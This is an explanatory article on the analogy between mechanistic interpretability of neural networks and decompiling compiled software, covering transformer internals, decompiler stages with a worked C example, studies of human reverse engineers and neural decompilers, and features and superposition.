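# Reverse-engineering neural networks by analogy to decompiling compiled programs

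## Compiled programs, trained networks and the comparison between them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. Researchers in the field often compare a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is missing, and explaining the network to decompiling the program. How well the comparison holds depends on what each term means in software and what, if anything, corresponds to it in a network.

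### Source code, compilers and binaries

Source code is the form of a program that people write, read and edit. It has names, comments, types that declare what kind of value each name holds, and visible structure such as loops and conditions. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine can run. Each instruction performs a small operation, such as copying a number from memory into a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots), adding the values in two registers, or jumping to another place in the program if a comparison has a certain result. The processor doesn't need names or comments, so the compiler discards most of them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) write in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* that compiling C and C++ removes local variables, types, symbol tables (which match names to addresses) and high-level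 control structures.

A decompiler turns a binary back into readable code with the same behaviour. It cannot recover the original text, because many different sources compile to the same instructions and one source line can compile to many different instruction sequences. Liu and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, so no procedure solves every case, and that people mostly read decompiled C code and seldom recompile it. Even in software, then, decompiling produces a reconstruction whose names are guesses.

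### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network also consists of a file and something that runs it. The architecture is a fixed scheme that specifies which numbers to multiply, which to add and where to send the results. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that fill in this scheme. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

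Engineers choose a network's architecture, its training data and the measure of error, but they almost never set its weights by hand. They start from random weights, run the network on an example and measure how far its output is from the desired one. Then they calculate, for every weight at once, which direction of change would reduce that error, and shift each weight slightly in that direction. Repeating these steps over many examples is called gradient descent.

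Many of the experiments on the comparison concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits interpretability work. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token embedding is a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream without overwriting it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

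Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores the current position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those positions, mixed in those proportions, to the current position's residual stream. An MLP layer consists of many neurons and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

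Nelson Elhage, a software engineer who joined the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote each of these parts as a few lines of code in *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs. In that code, a neuron is a pair of vectors. The neuron multiplies the first vector entry by entry with the residual stream and sums the products. It passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Then it scales the second vector by the result and adds it to the stream. That is all a neuron does, but GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose dimensions Elhage uses, has 49,152 of them in each of its 96 layers. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues reported little success in understanding them.

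### The maximum of two numbers, written twice

Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers. In source code it is one line:

`m = a if a > b else b`

A compiler might turn the line into these machine steps:

1. Load the number at one memory address into register 1.
2. Load the number at another address into register 2.
3. Compare the two registers.
4. If register 1 is larger, jump to step 6.
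5. Copy register 2 into register 1.
6. Store register 1 at a third address.

The compiled program no longer contains the names a, b and m or the word "else", so a reader has to work out from the comparison and the jump that the third address ends up holding a maximum.

A network can compute the maximum of a and b as b + ReLU(a − b). With a = 7 and b = 3, the difference is 4, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the result is 3 + 4 = 7. With a = 2 and b = 5, the difference is −3, ReLU returns 0, and the result is 5. In a transformer whose residual stream has only three entries, holding a, b and a second copy of b, one neuron can do this with input weights (1, −1, 0) and output weights (0, 0, 1). The neuron adds ReLU(a − b) to the third entry, which then holds the maximum. These six weights are the whole program. It has no comparison or jump instructions, and only the bend in ReLU at zero implements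 the condition.

An engineer could get the same outputs with other numbers, for example by doubling the first vector and halving the second. The engineer could also rotate the three-entry space and adjust everything that writes to it or reads from it to match. The six numbers would then be untidy fractions, but the outputs would not change. Elhage and colleagues point out that every transformer's residual stream allows such rotations, so a trained network need not keep a in one entry and b in another.

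### Olah's table

The fullest short statement of the comparison comes from Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022. Olah, who helped start Anthropic after leading interpretability work at OpenAI, set out the parallels in a table:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
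| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The top row pairs the two activities. Below it, the parameters correspond to the binary because they are the file one receives and has to understand. The architecture corresponds to the processor, or to a virtual machine (a processor imitated in software), because it runs whatever parameters it is given. Activations correspond to memory because both hold intermediate results that differ from run to run. The bottom row divides that memory into meaningful pieces, matching a variable in a program to a neuron or a feature direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Olah thinks finding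 these pieces is arguably the central task of the field. Source code has no row, and Olah (2023) remarked in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training never passes through a stage like it.

The table's row for parameters is less settled than it looks. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened weights to compiled assembly instructions. Elhage, in Made of Bugs, instead treats the architecture and its layers as the instructions and the weights as operands, the values on which instructions act. The maximum example partly supports both views. Changing the neuron's vectors to (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) makes the same architecture return the minimum, so the weights do determine which function the network computes. But each weight is a number used in a multiplication that the architecture performs whatever the weight's value, not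 an instruction like "compare" or "jump". Someone reading weights therefore lacks the landmarks that someone reading a binary can look for.

### Why code is shorter than a list of its inputs

Olah used the comparison to answer the worry that no one could understand a large network. A network is a function, and the simplest way to understand a function is to know its output for every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts, far too many to check. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, a difficulty known as the curse of dimensionality.

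Programmers face the same difficulty and overcome it by reading code. Two 32-bit integers can form 2<sup>64</sup> different pairs, but a programmer can check the line that computes their maximum without testing every pair. Olah calls code a "non-exponential description" of a program's behaviour because it covers an enormous space of inputs without listing them. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, so reading them might make the network understandable in the same way.

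Olah also considers other ways around the problem. One could study toy networks with few input dimensions, or study a network's behaviour only near a single input, roughly as saliency maps do when they highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. One could also argue that only realistic inputs matter. Olah once put a lot of work into this last idea but now doubts it, because realistic inputs still vary in too many ways. For example, any photograph could have an arbitrary object entering the frame from any side.

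The argument shows only that a finite description exists, which is trivially true because the weights file is one. It doesn't show that a person could follow the description, since a long lookup table would also be finite. Olah in effect grants this by adding the condition that we can somehow understand the parameters. On size, Olah points out in the note that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often come to understand them, though Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the largest carefully understood piece of a network at about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions, or millions of times as many. The operating-system comparison does not by itself close that gap.

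### Three jobs that share a name

People use "reverse-engineering a network" for jobs that start from different materials. The comparison with decompiling is about the job of an interpretability researcher, who has the weights and wants to find the algorithm they carry out.

An outsider who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs wants the weights or, failing that, a working copy. Liu and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to collect input-output pairs and train a local model on them. This requires suitable inputs, training hardware and, in general, advance knowledge of the architecture. If it works, the result is a second network that is no easier to understand than the original.

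An analyst may instead have an executable file and want to recover the model compiled into it. Companies sometimes use a special compiler to turn a finished network's architecture and weights into machine code for a particular chip. Liu and colleagues built a decompiler for such files, called BTD. It first uses a trained classifier to recognise which stretches of machine code perform each network operation, then runs the program to see how the operations connect. Finally, it works through the instructions with symbols in place of numbers and uses the resulting formulas to recover the dimensions and weights. BTD processed 65 executables, nearly 3 million instructions in all, in 60 hours. For VGG, an image classifier with over 100 million parameters, the error rate in the recovered parameters was below 0.1% with one compiler and zero with another.

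BTD is a decompiler in the ordinary sense, and it works very well. It recovers the weights as part of the source, whereas interpretability researchers treat the weights as the binary, so their work begins about where BTD stops.

### How the wording took hold

*Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's (2024) history of the term, traces the comparison with code to a 2015 essay in which Olah likened networks to functional programs. A functional program feeds the output of one function into the next without altering stored values, and a stack of network layers has a similar structure. The essay compared networks to the way programmers write code, and the idea of running a compiler backwards came later.

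The analogy was in circulation by November 2019, when evhub (2019) summarised long exchanges with Olah in a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. evhub attributes to Olah the idea of "a reverse compilation process" that turns a network into code people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but would still be faithful to the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of articles on circuits in March 2020. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" to that series, and report that Olah coined the term to distinguish the work from saliency maps.

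The comparison to a compiled binary appears in February 2021, in the opening lines of an article by Voss and colleagues. Ten months later, Elhage and colleagues wrote the sentence that others repeated, comparing interpretability to a programmer's attempt to turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Saphra and Wiegreffe call this the first explicit definition of the field. They also quote a 2024 workshop's definition that mentions reverse engineering but not binaries, and note that many authors now apply the term to any inspection of a model's internals.

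The stronger ambition persists alongside the looser usage. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 research note, starts from the hope of reading a network like a computer program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses "decompilation" to name an actual procedure that turns small trained transformers into short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

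In one recent experiment, the comparison is literal. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write out the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without training it or using tools. GPT-6 Astra succeeded, apparently by devising a strategy and translating it into weights. Two models then received Astra's weights, along with the game's rules and source code, but could not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

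Ordinarily trained networks look quite different from written ones. The two written networks that played well, one by Astra and one by Claude Opus 5.5, had only 4% and 6% of their weights set, while a network trained on the game had nearly all of them set, mostly to small values. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious set of rules to translate. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained one. Perfectly decompiling a network that began as a program is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinarily trained networks can be decompiled.

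Three doubts remain about comparing trained networks to compiled programs. First, nobody wrote a source program for a trained network, so there may be no original for a decompiler to approximate. Second, the network's computation may be spread over many weights, with more features than neurons and overlapping feature directions (called superposition), so that no part makes sense alone. Third, nobody designed the mechanism, so a reader who is stuck cannot ask what the designer meant it to do.

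## How software reverse engineers recover a program, and which methods transfer

People have written decompilers since the 1960s and have long divided the work into stages. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda et al., 2026) credits a 1994 doctoral thesis by Cifuentes with the framework that researchers still use. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists the stages in traditional tools such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays as disassembly, lifting, control-flow graph recovery, data-flow analysis, type inference, structuring and output.

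### A loop, compiled and decompiled

This function, in the language C, adds up an array (a row of numbers stored one after another in memory):

```
/* Total of this month's invoices, in cents */
int sum_invoices(const int *amounts, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += amounts[i];
    return total;
}
```

A compiler for an ordinary PC processor could turn it into eight instructions. Line numbers stand in for addresses here, and eax, ecx, esi and rdi are registers (rcx is the full-width name for ecx):

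```
1  xor eax, eax
2  xor ecx, ecx
3  cmp ecx, esi
4  jge 8
5  add eax, [rdi + rcx*4]
6  add ecx, 1
7  jmp 3
8  ret
```

The binary holds only bytes. A disassembler looks up which instruction each group of bytes encodes. For example, 03 04 8F encodes the instruction on line 5. Instructions differ in length and data can sit between them, so if the disassembler starts at the wrong byte, it produces nonsense.

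Lifting rewrites the instructions in an intermediate representation, a simpler language that makes every effect explicit and does not depend on the processor. Line 5 becomes three operations: compute the address rdi + 4 × rcx, load the four bytes stored there, and add them to eax. Line 3 passes its result to line 4 through hidden status bits in the processor, which the lifted version replaces with a plain condition, "if ecx is at least esi, go to 8".

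To build the control-flow graph, the decompiler cuts the program into blocks that always run from top to bottom and draws an arrow from each block to any block that can run next. The blocks here are lines 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8. The arrow from line 7 back to line 3 shows a loop.

Data-flow analysis follows each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. The function sets register eax to zero, adds one array element to it on each pass through the loop, and leaves the result there at the end. It reads rdi and esi without ever setting them, so the caller must supply them. By convention, compilers for Linux pass a function's first two inputs in these registers, which confirms that rdi and esi hold the function's inputs.

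To recover types, reverse engineers look at how the instructions use each value. Line 5 uses rdi as an address and steps through memory four bytes at a time, so rdi points to an array of four-byte values. Line 4 uses the jump for signed numbers, so the count and the index can be negative. But the add instruction works the same way on signed and unsigned integers, and nothing else in the code shows which kind the array holds.

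Structuring replaces jumps with loops and conditions. A loop with its test at the top can be written as either `while` or `for`, which compile to the same instructions, so the decompiler has to pick one. Where no pattern fits, it leaves a `goto`, a jump that makes code hard to follow. Abusabha and Hwang describe a tool, SAILR, which looks for jumps that particular compiler optimisations create and undoes them, but leaves jumps the programmer may have intended.

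The output, in the style of Ghidra, looks like this:

```
int FUN_00101129(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    int iVar2 = 0;
    while (iVar2 < param_2) {
        iVar1 = iVar1 + param_1[iVar2];
        iVar2 = iVar2 + 1;
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

The decompiler recovered the arithmetic, the loop and the two inputs, but not the comment, the names, the unit (cents) or the `const` that marked the array as read-only. A reader could not tell from the recovered function alone that it adds up money.

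### Neural decompilers

Tools can only guess the names lost in compilation. Shimane and colleagues sorted 394 studies of decompilation and found that 277 used classical methods, which still dominate the early stages and control-flow structuring. The other 117 used machine learning, mostly to recover names, tidy a decompiler's output or translate whole functions at once.

Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, show the trade-off between correctness and readability on a small C function that factors a number. Ghidra's version was correct but full of names like iVar1. A neural decompiler, LLM4Decompile, returned readable code that lacked the condition for leaving the loop at the right time, so its results were wrong. Decaf generates many candidates, compiles each one and uses a second model to compare the resulting machine code with the target. On a benchmark of real C functions compiled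 with optimisation, 83.9% of its answers passed the functional tests, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier neural model.

The errors fall roughly where the summing loop suggests they would. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) gave LLM4Decompile the correct source up to a given point and checked its first guess for the next token. It was right for 88.5% of brackets and other structural symbols but only 76.3% of names. Keywords did slightly worse, at 73.8%, which Mächtle and colleagues attribute to words like `const` that leave no trace in the binary. They also found that 100 samples usually include a correct program, but that it is hard to pick out. On one benchmark, the samples included a correct program for 92.7% of functions, but the best selection method that didn't run the code chose one for only 73.3%.

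Software reverse engineers can tolerate guesses because they can check them against something more reliable. For example, *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) tests whether a neural decompiler's output is equivalent to the uglier but more trustworthy output of a conventional decompiler.

### How people read binaries

Decompiler output is only the start of an analyst's work. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to share their screens while repeating their work on a recent program of their choice. None had known beforehand how the program was organised. Their work fell into three phases.

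In the overview phase, the reverse engineers looked for a place to start. Fifteen listed the program's text strings and its calls to system and library functions, and seven ran it to see what it did. In the next phase, sub-component scanning, they skimmed promising functions for "beacons", patterns that suggest what code is for without a close reading. One malware analyst saw the addresses of well-known websites next to code that opens connections, and inferred that the program was checking whether it was online.

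In the last phase, focused experimentation, they tested hypotheses, mostly by running the program. Twelve used a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen point and shows its memory. Five altered the binary to force it down a particular path. One suspected that some malware used the Blowfish cipher, so they downloaded a public version, ran it and the malware on a file of zeros, and compared the results. Nobody read more than 50 lines of code line by line.

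The study of volunteers replaying old jobs had only sixteen participants, but a larger experiment also found that experts read selectively. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues tracked 72 people as they worked through unfamiliar binaries. The experts visited fewer blocks of code than the novices and took less than two seconds to dismiss 22% of the blocks they did visit.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied how access to a language model changes analysts' work. They first surveyed 153 practitioners who had used such models for reverse engineering. The most common use was summarising functions, at 64%. Then 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs of 26 functions, one imitating a server and the other an encrypted file manager. Each participant had a model's help with one of the two, chosen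 at random. Participants could read decompiled code but not run it, and researchers scored their written explanations from 0 to 8. The sessions totalled 109 hours.

With a model's help, novices' score per minute rose by about 98% and became statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' rate hardly changed. The models were from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o was the default). Today's models are much stronger, so experts might now gain more.

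One finding that may last longer is that participants who recovered more names, types and comments by hand understood the programs better. Those filled in by a model showed no such relation, so a well-labelled program is not proof that anyone has understood it. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about it. The cause could also run the other way, since a function is easier to name once one understands it.

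### Perfect decompilation

Scoring an explanation from 0 to 8 takes judgement. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test called perfect decompilation, in which the analyst must write source code that recompiles to the identical binary with the same compiler and options. In practice, it compares the machine instructions of each function after replacing memory addresses with labels. The analyst knows exactly when to stop, and anyone can check the result with a simple comparison.

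They tried it in a 24-hour competition with 23 binaries in five programming languages. Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 produced at least one perfect solution, and only one binary went unsolved. The organisers had supplied the right compiler and some starter code, which a working analyst would often lack. Machines can now do much of this for single functions. On the benchmark above, Decaf's output matched the original byte for byte in 70.9% of cases, against 19.1% for the earlier model.

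The unsolved binary shows how strict the test is. Both leading teams wrote programs that passed every functional test and matched at least 90% of the instructions. One missed only because it set up a variable slightly differently, which made the compiler assign different registers. Burk and colleagues call this kind of struggle "fighting with the compiler".

Training does not take a program as input, so someone who has written down a network's algorithm cannot feed it back in and compare the weights. Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, could compile the written algorithm, but its weights look very different from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a conversion step to make compiled transformers more realistic, but that step aims only for a similar overall distribution of weights. Requiring identical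 weights would be too strict anyway, because rotating the residual stream changes the weights without changing the outputs.

One could instead require identical outputs. The Python programs that language models wrote from Astra's Breakout weights met that standard in every game state tested. But Burk and colleagues point out that tests prove little about a program without a measure of how many of its paths they exercise. Ordinary code has branches one can count, whereas a standard transformer performs the same multiplications on every input. Its closest equivalent to branches is the pattern of which neurons are on or off, and a hundred ReLU neurons already allow up to 2<sup>100</sup> patterns.

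Exactness alone is also easier to achieve than it sounds. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* shows that, under a simplifying assumption about how the network rescales its activations, one can translate a GPT-2-type transformer into a RASP-like program with exactly the same behaviour. That program becomes readable only if a second step can prune most of it away. Similarly, an assembler can usually turn a full list of instructions back into a working binary, but the list doesn't explain the software. A network's version of perfect decompilation would therefore have to limit the length of the description as well as test its behaviour.

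### Reading weights without running the network

Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is the most direct attempt to apply reverse engineers' practices to neural networks. It is a set of notes published in December 2022 after a call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. Nanda had assumed that the goal was to turn a whole binary back into source code. Yona replied that this is extremely hard and rarely the goal. Experts make educated guesses, find the part of the program that matters to their question, and examine only that part closely.

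That is encouraging for anyone with a narrow question about a network, such as how it does addition. It helps less with finding out whether a network contains any dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour could be in a part nobody chose to examine.

Yona distinguished static analysis, which examines the code, from dynamic analysis, which examines the program as it runs. Nanda likened static analysis to analysing a model's weights, and dynamic analysis to analysing the model on various inputs. Static analysis transfers less well, because the reverse engineers Votipka and colleagues studied oriented themselves using strings and library calls, and a weights file has neither. In a language model, the only labelled parts are the embedding and unembedding tables at the two ends, which connect vectors to known tokens.

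Yona's example of a good clue was floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers with fractional parts), which is common in image decompression but unusual in most other code. A block full of these multiplications, called from code that handles images, is therefore very probably a decompressor. This clue is worthless in a neural network, where almost everything is floating-point multiplication. The notes also record a "big disanalogy", which is that it takes a great deal of effort to work out how a network represents anything, whereas software stores its inputs in standard, well-known ways.

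### Debuggers and interventions on activations

Dynamic methods do much better. Yona's method for finding where Photoshop checks its serial number is to set a breakpoint, which pauses the program, on every call that opens a pop-up window, then enter a wrong number and see which breakpoint triggers. The analyst can then follow the call stack, a record of which function called which, back to the check.

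A researcher with a network's weights can record every activation on any input, overwrite any of them and run the remaining layers to see what changes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* uses such interventions to decide which parts of a translated program to delete. Software reverse engineers can seldom observe and alter a running program so easily. One of Votipka and colleagues' participants had to disable malware's check for debuggers, and another, working on software from a cheap camera, decided that getting it to run would take too long.

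The results are harder to interpret than a debugger's, though. A network has no call stack, and every layer reads a residual stream to which all earlier layers have added, so pausing at one layer does not show which earlier component produced the information it uses. Overwriting values is also riskier. When an analyst forces a software check to return "false", the program receives a value its author planned for. Setting an activation to zero may create a combination of values that never arises in normal use, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about what the component usually does.

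### Library signatures and recurring motifs

Much of any binary is standard library code, and reverse engineers try not to analyse it twice. Hex-Rays uses FLIRT to recognise known library functions by their signatures and label them automatically. FLIRT works because the same library, built with the same compiler, leaves nearly the same bytes in every program.

Nanda proposed something similar for networks. Researchers would train the simplest possible toy model to perform a chosen behaviour, work out how it does so, extract a fingerprint of the mechanism and scan a large network for it. Nanda called a match non-rigorous evidence. The approach has some promise because researchers have found certain motifs, such as induction heads (attention heads that help continue a repeated sequence), in many separately trained transformers.

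The fingerprint would have to describe what a component does, however, such as which positions an attention head attends to, rather than list its weights, because two networks can hold the same mechanism in different coordinates. Abusabha and Hwang describe a similar approach in software, a tool called UNSTRIP that identifies functions by the requests they make to the operating system. It tolerates compiler changes better than exact signatures do, but it works mainly on functions that do little besides make such requests. A component in the middle of a network has no such contact with the outside, so its fingerprint has to be based on its behaviour on a sample of inputs.

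### Automatic passes

Florian Magin, who had spent three years working on automated reverse engineering, replied that Nanda's notes left out the tools. In Magin's view, analysts can skim and guess because software developed over decades does the tedious work first. When an analyst opens a large binary, the tool may run for hours before the analyst reads anything, building graphs of control and data flow and replacing familiar groups of instructions with single labelled operations. Magin thought automation mattered more to interpretability than the manual habits did, because studying toy models by hand is worthwhile only if tools can later find the same structures in large models.

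Magin also guessed that a network drawn as a graph of operations may already be at the level of a decompiler's intermediate representation. If so, interpretability researchers can skip disassembly and lifting and borrow the later stages, which search a graph for patterns and replace them with larger units. A network's architecture does leave nothing to disassemble, but the later stages seem harder to borrow. In the summing loop example, they relied on facts about individual instructions, such as that line 4 compares signed numbers, and a graph of matrix multiplications provides few such facts.

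Compilers often copy a short function into every place that uses it, a practice called inlining. Magin expected networks to pose a further difficulty because they would not keep their functions separate as compilers usually do, but inlining makes that contrast weaker than Magin supposed. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) names widespread inlining as a main obstacle to matching binaries with their source. Tools for undoing it exist, but Abusabha and Hwang note that one tool's accuracy drops when several functions end up in the same stretch of code. A network that mixes many mechanisms in one layer would pose a harder version of that problem.

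Interpretability researchers have begun to automate too, often by asking a language model to describe a neuron or feature from the inputs that activate it most. Basque and colleagues' results give reason for caution. Access to a model raised the average number of names, types and comments in experts' programs from 54 to 84, without a matching gain in understanding. After a model pointed out a security flaw that did not exist, three participants reported it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function. A software analyst can settle whether a suggestion is right by reading or running the function, but a wrong label on a feature is harder to expose because there is no agreed list of what the feature could mean.

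### What a weights file lacks

Processor manuals define every instruction. The bytes 03 04 8F mean "add the array element to the total" only in the summing loop, but in every program they load four bytes from a computed address and add them to eax. A decompiler can build on that fixed meaning. The operations in a network also have exact definitions, but they are so uniform that the definitions explain almost nothing about what a particular network does. A weight's role depends on what the number it multiplies represents and on thousands of neighbouring weights.

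Programs like the summing loop also work with discrete values. The loop's counter can be 3 or 4 but not 3.2, and the test in line 4 either passes or fails. When an analyst changes one instruction, the program usually either breaks or runs as before. In a neural network, an activation of 0.03 might be a faint signal or noise, and removing it might shift the output by a hundredth of a percent. Someone pruning a network has to choose a threshold below which to discard a part, and a different threshold can give a different explanation.

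Compiler conventions save reverse engineers a lot of reading. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study recognised a function's opening instructions as the compiler's routine saving of values, skipped them, and then identified the function's inputs from the registers that held them. Such knowledge carries over from one binary to the next because the same few compilers produced them. Gradient descent is also a standard tool, but it has no rule for where a network stores information. Learning where one network stores a piece of information therefore does not tell a researcher where to look in another, even one with the same architecture and training data.

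Finally, reverse engineers of neural networks lack training examples. Anyone can make training data for a neural decompiler by compiling public source code. *Decompile-Bench* contains two million pairs of source and binary functions, selected from 100 million, and Shypula and colleagues trained Decaf on about 1.3 million pairs. No such pairs exist for trained networks, because no one has the source.

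The nearest substitute is to compile known programs into weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates random RASP programs, compiles them with Tracr and trains a decompiler on the resulting pairs of programs and weights. Random programs are easy to produce in bulk, but most do nothing useful. Collections of meaningful programs are far smaller. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes one with 121 programs, written by GPT-4.

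The main difficulty is that a model trained on pairs of programs and Tracr-compiled networks learns to undo Tracr, and adding more programs would not fix this. Neural decompilers for software are also sensitive to differences between their training examples and the programs they are given. Earlier researchers had judged LLM4Decompile unsuitable for obfuscated binaries, but Mächtle and colleagues got it to solve up to 88.8% of them by training it further on obfuscated examples and choosing among many candidate outputs. They could make those examples because they had the source code and the obfuscating tool. Doing the same for gradient descent would require many ordinarily trained networks whose algorithms were already known.

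## Variables: finding the units a network stores information in

In a binary, a variable is a stretch of memory, or a register, whose contents keep one meaning for as long as the program needs them. In the summing loop, eax held the running total and ecx held the counter. The processor has no record of these roles, so an analyst works out where a variable begins and ends from the instructions that use it. Suppose a function receives an address and reads one byte there, four bytes at offset 4, and eight bytes at offset 8. If no instruction reads across those boundaries, the address probably points to a record with three fields. The gap after the first byte is padding, which compilers add so that larger values start at convenient addresses.

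Position alone isn't always enough to identify a variable, because compilers reuse memory once the program has finished with a value. The same four bytes may hold a price early in a function and a date later on. Data-flow analysis can separate the two, because the program never reads the price again after writing the date.

### Olah's argument for splitting up activations

Olah argues that interpretability researchers, like people reverse-engineering a program, need to find variables. A reader learns very little from a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how strongly one activation affects a later one, so nobody can say what the weight is for without knowing what both activations represent. But a layer's activations form a vector with thousands of entries, which can take far too many values for anyone to study them all. A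 computer's memory also has too many possible states to study, but programmers can understand it because it is divided into variables that they can think about one at a time. Olah concludes that researchers must likewise divide activations into parts that can be understood independently.

Transformers that have only attention layers are an exception. With the attention proportions held fixed, the rest of the network is linear, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together and describe each path from input token to output token without interpreting anything in between. Olah compares this to describing a short function by its arguments and return value. The method doesn't work for ordinary transformers because their MLP layers include a nonlinear step.

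Olah considers variables even more important than modularity, the division of a program into separate functions. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but Olah finds the thought of a program whose memory didn't divide into coherent variables "terrifying".

The premise about weights seems right, since the six weights in the maximum example made sense only to a reader who already knew which entries held a and b. The conclusion is less certain, because the argument shows that researchers need separable parts but not that trained networks have them. Programmers divide software memory neatly partly because this makes it easier to think about, but nobody lays out a network's activations for that reason. Some researchers split up the weights instead of the activations.

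### Neurons as a memory layout

Olah does give a reason to expect some order. Rotating the residual stream changes no outputs, so its individual entries have no special status, but neurons inside an MLP layer do because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If an engineer first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, the inputs become about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

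Olah says a layer has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out certain axes like this. Processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related bits together. Similarly, activation functions often make a network more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron.

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

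Whether such a neuron holds one variable or two depends on what a feature is, and Olah says a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining a feature as any property people can put into words excludes features people don't understand. Defining it as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units a network's representation breaks down into, or as the things the network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. These last two definitions both assume that such units exist.

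### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which feature directions overlap. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. The network stores a set of active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the sum points in that direction. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero.

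| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the result is exact. With two, each reads as half its true strength, because each arrow subtracts 1/2 from the other's reading. A later neuron therefore receives 1/2 for feature 1 both when the feature is fully present alongside another and when it is half present by itself. When all three are active, the arrows sum to zero.

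The scheme therefore works only for features that are rarely active together. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the general form of the activation vector as a sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere with each other much less than in the example.

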